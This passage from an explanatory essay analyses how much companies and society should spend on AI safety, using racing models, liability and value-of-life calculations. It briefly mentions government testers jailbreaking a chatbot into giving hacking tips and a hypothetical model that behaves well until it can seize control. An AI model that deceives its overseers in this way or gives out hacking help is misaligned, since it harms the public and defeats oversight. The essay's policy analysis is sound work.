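Vaguer comparisons have the same weakness. *AI Companies Spending Billions on Frontier Models* (2026), an entry in an online database, compares more than $200 billion of infrastructure and development commitments with government spending on safety, and describes the British institute's budget as "a tiny fraction" of what one developer spends on training runs. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI's final training run cost about $480 million in 2024, or 9.6% of about $5 billion. The institute's present budget is nearly a fifth of that. Spending on training has grown greatly since then,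 so the description may now be accurate, but the entry gives no figures to support it.

Fairer comparisons still show a large imbalance, such as the 16 to 1 ratio in Anthropic's research compute. Even if everyone agreed on the ratio, deciding whether it is too high would take a separate argument. Growiec and Prettner (2026) make one in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They start from how much people would lose in a catastrophe and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

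### What outsiders can do that companies can't

A public institute can test competing companies' models with the same methods and has no product to sell. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. Its testers recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips after about six hours of work. They share such findings so the companies can fix the faults. Transformer notes that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found.

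Governments also have expertise and contacts that companies lack. People who have worked in intelligence can judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, and officials can pass a warning to the agencies that protect power stations and hospitals. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Security experts cited them widely because they offered a check on claims that Anthropic had a commercial interest in making.

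But the institute needed Anthropic's permission to do it. It has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reports that companies don't give it information about how they train their models. Its staff can find that a model behaves dangerously but may not be able to tell why. A company that disliked the results could refuse to let the institute test its next model before release, and the institute would have to wait until the model was public. The institute also, understandably, keeps much of its research private, which makes it harder for other researchers to check or build on its work.

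In April 2026 the White House removed the American centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order. A larger budget would not by itself let the centre publish them. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and ABC News reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

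OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. A developer may want a respected tester because a good result reassures customers, or because a single federal tester is easier to deal with than fifty states. Neither motive makes the tests worse, provided the developer cannot influence which results are published.

Company funding is a harder problem when a public body relies on it. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits are worth their full price only if the lab would otherwise have paid for that much usage, and they may cost the companies less than £200 million to provide. They also give the lab a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models it may need to criticise.

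Philanthropic funders can also have ties to AI companies. Curi describes Coefficient Giving as having close ties to many leading AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a grant that led to stricter limits on the company's models could reduce the money the foundation has left to give.

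## Why a competing company may spend too little

Public bodies and charities have so little to spend that the effort put into AI safety depends mostly on developers. The standard economic argument is that a developer will spend less on safety than would be best for society, even if its managers understand the dangers well. It rests on three premises: most of the harm from a disaster would fall on outsiders, rivals benefit from safety knowledge they did not pay for, and time spent on safety can make a company lose its lead.

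### The argument in numbers

Suppose an extra $1 billion of safety work would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. (All figures here are invented.) If the disaster would cost society $10 trillion, the work is worth $10 billion to society. The company can lose only its own value, say $500 billion, so the work is worth $0.5 billion to the company, which won't spend $1 billion on it. Economists call the rest of the loss an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A company with no competitors would make the same choice.

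Such a company would still spend something on safety, because the first precautions usually achieve the most. The table is based on the assumption that each additional $1 billion achieves less than the one before.

| Successive spending | Cut in the chance of disaster | Worth to society | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1 percentage point | $100 billion | $5 billion |
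| Second $1 billion | 0.3 points | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Third $1 billion | 0.1 points | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Fourth $1 billion | 0.03 points | $3 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Fifth $1 billion | 0.01 points | $1 billion | $0.05 billion |

The company stops after spending $2 billion, but society would gain from the third and fourth billion and break even on the fifth. The argument is about the additional spending a company turns down, so a large safety budget is not evidence against it.

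The gap shrinks as the company becomes more valuable. If it were worth $2 trillion, the third billion would be worth $2 billion to it, so it would spend the money. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Owners with that much to lose have more reason to prevent a disaster, but Mills points out that such valuations also pressure the companies to keep offering better models.

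The second premise widens the gap. Suppose the third billion pays for a method that two rivals can copy for free, and the method also cuts the chance of a disaster at each of them by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to society triples to $30 billion. The company gains a little from its rivals' safety, because an accident at one developer could bring strict rules or public hostility for all of them. If an accident at a rival would cost the company $200 billion, the method is worth $0.9 billion to the company, which is less than the $1 billion it costs. Each of the three companies would rather wait for another to pay for the method and then copy it.

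The third premise adds a cost. If the work delays the company's next model and lowers its chance of leading the market by one percentage point, and leadership is worth $500 billion, the company loses another $5 billion on average. Society loses much less, because some other company leads instead. Most formal models of AI races are about this cost.

### Rivals and information

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

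A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, where n is the number of teams, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and its AI is now less safe. The two are equal when

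s = µ/(en)

or, if that comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More rivals make each team less careful because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own recklessness.

If each team knows only its own skill, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so less skilled teams take bigger risks. If all teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the results when µ is 2 and e is 1.

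| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More rivals can lower the risk of disaster when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. The winner is then likely to be a team skilled enough to win while being careful, and adding teams makes this more likely. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

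Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the race became more dangerous when teams knew more. That result depends on the teams choosing only once, so it isn't necessarily a reason for companies to keep their progress secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither controls. If capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

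In one equilibrium, two firms that are level with each other both pause without a government making them when capability is only a little ahead of safety, and race when it is far ahead. But racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even if safety improves almost as fast as capability can. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this model, presumably because a firm can't match a rival's pause if it can't observe it. So the case for secrecy is weak wherever companies can watch and respond to one another.

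### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if someone reaches AGI.

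When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, each races to build AGI even though it expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. In an invented example, AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the winner if there were no catastrophe, a catastrophe would cost each firm's owners $3 trillion, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The winner's expected loss is $0.2 trillion (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3). A firm that lets a rival win has an expected loss of $0.9 trillion, because the catastrophe would hit it as well. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each does better by racing if the other will race anyway.

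Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as favouring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This assumes that the number of firms would stay low once governments began to support them.

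Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of shared danger. His model follows AI from the automation of coding to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it would lower the total danger by at least

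Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and r is how much a lab values getting its profits a month sooner. The term κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs this comes to about 8.3% a month, of which competition for the prize contributes 7.5%. If the labs all followed one rule chosen for their joint benefit, 0.25% would be enough. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance.

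These figures describe a scenario, and the large role of competition in it results partly from Gan's assumptions. He assumed that three racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, and set κ to match. When he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, competition for the prize explains on average 44% of the extra risk from racing, down from 65%. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

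| Number of labs | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |

The model also leaves out losses to the public. Its common rule maximises only the labs' joint value, so even perfectly coordinated labs would move too fast for society if most of the harm fell on outsiders.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms release too early when being first brings a large advantage, but may also hold back so that rivals run the experiments and take the risks. AI companies' behaviour in recent years looks much more like the first case.

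### When compute or safety gets cheaper

It is tempting to think that cheaper inputs would ease the conflict by letting companies afford both speed and safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show when this fails. In their model, companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

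s = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

A measures how productive safety work is, α measures how strongly safety responds to more compute, and β measures how strongly performance does. θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. When two identical companies compete, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

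Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and a company starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Cheaper chips lead it to double the compute it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, its risk rises to 11.7%, because the extra safety work doesn't fully offset the danger added by a more capable system. If θ is 0.5, its risk falls to 8.5%. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so it is hard to tell which case applies.

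Making safety research alone more productive would work differently. In Gan's model, it makes catastrophe less likely even though companies respond by taking more risk. A 25% increase in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same pace, but they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tries, the faster pace cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

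### What customers pay for

Not all accidents mostly harm outsiders. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's files will probably lose the customer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and that such investment is hard to separate from improving the product. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, θ is low or even negative in such cases. They give the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable.

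How much safety customers demand depends on who they are. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers (CNAS, 2026). Consumers often know much less about a product than its maker does, and their use of it can harm other people. A developer that sells mainly to businesses therefore has a stronger commercial reason to be careful.

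When a company uses its own models internally, no customer can object. Internal use is growing as agents take over research, and CNAS warns that governments will find the risks hard to manage. The break-ins of 2026 happened during security tests, so buyers could not have prevented them by choosing a more reliable product.

Customers also have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, so commercial demand for safety is weakest for the disasters in the original argument. A business gains almost nothing when its supplier's model refuses to help someone else make a biological weapon, and an especially strict filter may annoy it by blocking harmless requests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that companies neglect catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports that leading companies rush their tests for dangerous capabilities.

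### Liability and reputation

Courts could make companies pay for the harm they do to others. Mills reports that many people who expect a safe future for AI, including President Trump, point to the threat of civil or criminal liability. This could work well for medium-sized accidents. A company worth $500 billion would have the right incentive to prevent a $100 billion accident if it had to pay for it in full. In a $10 trillion disaster, the same company would lose its $500 billion, leaving $9.5 trillion unpaid, so liability would barely affect its decisions. Anthropic has warned investors that insurance may not cover losses on that scale either.

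*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why liability could still help. The same alignment failure could cause a smaller disaster or an existential one, and a company about to release a model can't reliably tell how bad the failure would be. If the prospect of paying for a smaller disaster makes the company wait for an independent body to certify the model, the delay also reduces the risk of an existential one.

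That argument depends on the two kinds of disaster having a common cause. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to seize control would cause no small accidents to sue over. A company in a close race might also release the model anyway. The same paper finds conditions, called the "suicide region", where firms invest and release as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. It proposes making liability strict enough to deter this and sharing the prize so that being first matters less.

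Damage to its reputation can make a company bear some of the cost of the harm it causes, even if no court orders it to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved staff and compute towards safety after their models' break-ins became public. But this pressure depends on people finding out what happened and knowing whom to blame, and in this case it came only after the damage. Concern for its reputation also gives a company a reason to hide an incident, which a legal duty to report would partly counteract.

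### Whether a careful leader helps

A company that cares about safety might do more good leading the race than following. The models support this when the lead is large. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead if teams know one another's skill. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one company can make the risk of disaster as low as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized company can spend freely on safety.

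A small advantage can have the opposite effect. Helping a company that is only somewhat more worried than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous, because a rival that falls behind cuts corners to catch up and the careful company can't fully make up for it. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving a two-company version of the model for many sets of values, so their results are patterns rather than proofs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that falling behind pushed human players towards unsafe choices. This fits the model, although a game between strangers is very different from decision-making at a company.

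Amodei says a few months usually separate the leading American developers. That gap is closer to the small advantage than the large one, so a short delay may do less harm than companies fear. By the formula Gan uses for the contest, falling six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 30.9%. On a prize worth $500 billion, that would still be an expected loss of $12 billion, so a company would need a good reason to accept it.

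How rivals respond matters more for everyone else. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's scenario, if one of three labs slows to the pace the common rule would set, the others cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if the rule bound all three. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. One company's restraint may help, but these models give little reason to rely on it.

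Some critics doubt that a lead is worth much. An essay in Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds them up. It also argues that AI products have few of the network effects (where a product becomes more useful as more people use it) that would let the first company keep its market. If so, a company gives up less by slowing down than it thinks. However, easy copying would strengthen the second premise, because rivals could copy safety methods too.

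Gan considers the extreme case of copying, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, and in his model they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. He acknowledges that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would also read what they publish.

### What companies say about competition

According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that any steps towards slowing down, other than admitting independent evaluators, had to apply to the whole industry. This fits its warning that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

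Anthropic's recent results show why a developer might feel it has to release new models often. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. He considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blames it partly on a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. He expected growth to recover after Anthropic released a better model. Customers who pay by use can move their work to a rival within weeks, while Anthropic is committed to spending $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's.

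Even so, a company that grows by 45% in a bad quarter and holds more than $130 billion in cash is not struggling to survive. It risks losing its market position by waiting, but Anthropic later showed that it could tolerate some delay when it postponed training its next model by six weeks.

The whole industry faces this pressure. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. To profit from that spending, the leading developers have to stay ahead of one another and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are often cheaper to run. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and still gives talks to its staff, told Mills that people at the companies continually debate whether they should stop.

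Companies have an interest in blaming competition for what they want to do anyway, so a better test of their sincerity is whether they support rules that would bind them and their competitors. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want such rules out of self-interest, because common limits would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for regulation, which fits his explanation, although a company already ahead might also welcome rules that hold back its challengers.

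Six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees, but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan points out that it also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop their models, so each still gains as much as before by moving faster than the others.

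## How much society should be willing to pay

The argument that companies spend too little on safety depends on how much a disaster would cost everyone else. Economists can estimate at least part of that loss because governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths.

### The value of a statistical life

Nobody can tell in advance whose lives a safer road will save. To decide whether such a project is worth its cost, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the value US agencies use when they write safety rules.

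The same value puts a price on any other cut in risk:

willingness to pay = cut in the chance of death × value of a life

At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares this with US output of about $85,000 per person per year, but people would be paying to protect all their remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

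The calculation goes beyond the evidence, because the $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a thousand times larger.

Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19, which by his figures killed about 0.3% of people. The US gave up nearly 4% of its output as people limited their activity to avoid the disease, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. The comparison is loose because the 0.3% died despite the precautions, while his figure for AI is the risk before any spending to reduce it.

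### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. The best division is the one where the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar consumed. Jones writes this condition as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and δ is the remaining risk. V is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a low guess of 0.01 for η and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of output could be worthwhile.

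He then replaces the guess with a curve with diminishing returns. In his baseline, the risk starts at 1%, and half of it would remain no matter how much society spent. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The table shows the best budgets he calculates for this baseline and for versions that each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Share of output to spend each year | Risk that remains |
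|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better methods don't always justify a bigger budget. The best share to spend rises from 7.2% to 15.8% as spending becomes more effective, then falls to 12.5% as effectiveness increases further, because a smaller sum achieves most of the benefit.

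Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk at random from 0–2% and varying the other assumptions widely. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These results support the claim in the published chapter's abstract that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most cases.

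### A problem with the units

The baseline budget is hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. This overstates the value of safety relative to its cost by a factor of about ten. Jones's August 2025 slides for the paper use the same units.

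With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, the best budget is positive in about one case in six instead of two in three. If the starting risk can be as high as 10%, a range Jones also tries, it is positive in about half the cases.

A weaker version of Jones's conclusion still holds. Spending 1% of output a year for ten years would cost $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, it would cut the risk by about 0.03 points. It would be worthwhile if the starting risk were about 2.5% instead of 1%, or if spending were about two and a half times as effective at reducing the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%,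 depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates and his view of how effective spending is can still justify spending 1% of output.

Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of US output is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact right number to spend. In his slides, Jones calls spending a third of that 1%, about $100 billion, easy to justify. Spending that much for one year would cost each American about $290, so to be worthwhile it would need to cut the risk from AI by about 0.003 percentage points.

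### Why Growiec and Prettner's figure is higher

Growiec and Prettner ask what a benevolent planner would pay to remove the risk entirely. They break the risk into four steps. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the world's main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, they may still go wrong later, and p₄ is the probability that nobody can then correct them. The chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control is

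p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

The planner compares a risky future with a safe one in which consumption grows by 5–40% a year. The willingness to pay is the share of consumption that people in the safe future could give up every year, forever, and still be as well off as people in the risky one. When p₃ and p₄ are both 1%, that share is at least 10% in every case the paper calculates. It is 25% if consumption grows by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

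Growiec and Prettner describe these values as consistent with the very low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI threatens human survival. That comparison is misleading, because the calculation begins after AI has taken over. In their illustration of LeCun's view, transformative AI has only a 50% chance of arriving and then a 1% chance of taking over, which brings the overall risk down to about 0.01%. They note that these component figures are their own and not LeCun's. A planner facing a risk of about 0.01% would give up about 0.14% of consumption a year instead of 25%.

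The two papers differ in several other assumptions:

| | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1%, once, in about ten years | 1% at takeover, and a 1% chance of a fatal failure 50 years later |
| What money achieves | A year's output removes a quarter of the risk | The payment removes all of the risk |
| How long people pay | Until the danger arrives | For ever |
| Value of survival | $10 million per person | The value of a future with fast-growing consumption |

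The assumption about what spending achieves matters most. Jones tries to set a budget, while Growiec and Prettner calculate the most it would be worth paying for complete safety, which is not available at any price. Their figure does not depend on whether safety research works.

The value of survival explains much of the rest. For a single extinction risk p at the moment of takeover, the results in Growiec and Prettner's tables follow the formula

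share of consumption = 1 − e^(−p × (10.8 + g/r))

where g is the growth rate of consumption and r is the discount rate. The 10.8 reflects how far today's consumption is above the minimum needed to survive. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, removing a 1% risk is worth 19% of consumption a year. If people instead valued their remaining lives at Jones's 180 years of consumption, removing the same risk would be worth about 5% a year for ever. The difference comes mainly from the extraordinary wealth that Growiec and Prettner expect survivors to enjoy.

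Their figures assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. They call this conservative because, if extra wealth mattered less, the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction or would refuse to build such AI.

### The 37% rule

A result from computer security gives a reason to expect the best budget to be well below the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains the model, v is the chance of a breach, L is the loss it would cause, and vL is the expected loss. Spending z lowers the chance of a breach to s(z, v), so the firm chooses z to maximise

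[v − s(z, v)] × L − z

Suppose spending z lowers the chance of a breach exponentially, from v to s = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. If a breach would cause a loss of L, the best amount to spend is z = ln(kvL)/k. As a fraction of the expected loss without any spending, vL, this is ln(A)/A, where A = kvL. If A is 1 or less, no spending is worthwhile. The fraction peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when A is about 2.7. It falls to 23% when A is 10 and to 5% when A is 100, because a firm whose defences work very well can remove most of the danger by spending only a little.

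Maryland Smith (2007), the business school where Gordon and Loeb teach, says the result covers a broad group of such functions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the model to controls on what AI agents may do.

Jones's curve is exponential for the part of the risk that money can remove, so the 37% limit should apply to it. Removing half of a 1% risk is worth $50,000 per person, so the limit is about $18,000, or 2.2% of output a year for ten years. A budget of 1% is within that limit, but the baseline of 15.8% is far above it, which is another sign that the units are wrong.

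The rule assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, which may not hold for AI in general. Alignment research might instead produce many partial results that protect nobody until someone finds a method that works. If $50 billion achieved nothing and $100 billion removed the whole risk, spending the $100 billion would be worthwhile even if it came to 99% of the expected loss. Separately, Willemson argues that the model lacks a necessary mathematical restriction on how the remaining vulnerability depends on the original one, and proposes a more general family of functions.

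The model also treats the loss as a sum of money that a firm can average against its other gains and losses. A society can't do that with extinction, so it might reasonably pay more than the expected loss. The model is static, as Maryland Smith (2026) notes, although firms can update its inputs. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and money spent before a dangerous AI model exists may achieve more than money spent afterwards. The rule is a good reason not to treat willingness to pay as a budget, but it doesn't set a strict limit on spending to prevent an AI catastrophe.

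### Guesses about the risk

All these calculations start from a probability that nobody can measure. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from 0% to almost 100%. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. But they have little reason to forecast this carefully, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts if it happened.

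The table shows what removing the whole risk would be worth at $10 million a life.

| Chance of extinction | Whose estimate | Worth to each American | Share of US output if paid over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | The illustration of LeCun's view | $1,000 | 0.1% a year |
| 0.38% | Experienced forecasters ("superforecasters") | $38,000 | 4.5% a year |
| 1% | Jones's baseline | $100,000 | 12% a year |
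| 5% | Lower median in the survey of AI researchers | $500,000 | 59% a year |

Few people could pay the amount in the last row, so the simple formula is no longer reliable there. In the first row, the total for about 340 million Americans is still $34 billion a year, which is hundreds of times the combined annual budgets of the British and American testing bodies. A person could reject the more alarming estimates and still think governments should spend more, provided the money would remove a large part of the risk.

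But a method that can justify spending billions of dollars on the basis of a guess can do the same for any imaginable disaster, so the guess needs some support. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. An analyst who doubts this can lower the probability of disaster, but must then also guess how likely a misaligned superintelligence is to cause harm.

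### Whether the money would work

Someone who would pay $100,000 for a cure has not shown that a cure exists. Jones takes this seriously, which is why a third of his simulations recommend spending nothing. With consistent units, his condition for spending anything at all is roughly

(share of the removable risk that a year's output removes) × (value of removing all of it, in years of output) > 1

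In the baseline, that is about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so spending fails the test. It would pass if the removable risk were four times as large.

Jones doesn't propose how to spend $310 billion a year. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times column, says the money would presumably pay for computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. In his slides, Jones leaves the choice of methods open and asks whether slowing down or concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, might work. His estimates of effectiveness are assumptions, so they can't show whether existing safety work would benefit from more money.

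### The benefits that delay would forgo

Some ways of making AI safer also delay its potential benefits. Jones (2023) asks when society should continue with AI despite the danger. In his example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-off chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of consumption adds equally to well-being, people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra wealth matters less to them than that, they should accept 2% or less. But if AI also halves death rates by curing diseases, even fairly cautious people should accept 25%, because they care little whether they die of cancer or because of AI.

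Growiec and Prettner find a much stricter limit for cautious people. In their main example, with 30% growth, a planner should build transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. They leave medical benefits out of that example and point out that AI could also create new dangers, such as engineered diseases.

The 25% figure applies to a choice between building AI and never building it. Society could also wait, make AI safer and get most of the benefits later. The essay *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends Jones's model to allow for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that these possibilities weaken the case for accepting high risks.

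If AI could prevent deaths, a pause would still let more people die. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If AI could halve that rate immediately, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of nearly 0.4% of people now alive. To save more people now alive than would die because of it, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. That would be easy if the chance were 20%, but if it were 1%, the delay would have to remove about two-fifths of the risk. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, and fewer people would die because of the delay if medical benefits spread more slowly.

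The timing of a delay also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies pauses during an 18-month scenario like the one Gan uses for competing labs. If developing at full speed carries the same 75% chance of catastrophe, a one-month pause at the start would lower it to about 72%. Moving the idle research compute into safety research during that month would lower it to about 68%. From about month 16, an ordinary pause would increase the danger, because people would spend longer exposed to an already dangerous model and new knowledge would have little remaining risk to reduce.

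These costs come from slowing AI down, which not all safety spending does. A government that pays for more university research on alignment may not delay AI at all, though it gives up whatever else the money could have bought.

### Other claims on the money

The same money could reduce harm that is happening now. US agencies can approve a safety measure that costs up to about $10 million per expected death prevented, but cheaper ways to save lives should come first.

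Suppose a health programme could spend another $100 billion saving lives at $5,000 each (both invented figures), which would save 20 million people. To save as many lives in expectation, $100 billion of AI safety work would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.24 percentage points. That is about 80 times the reduction needed to justify the same spending under the US government's rule, which counts only American lives and values each at $10 million. A global charity and a US agency could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still make different choices.

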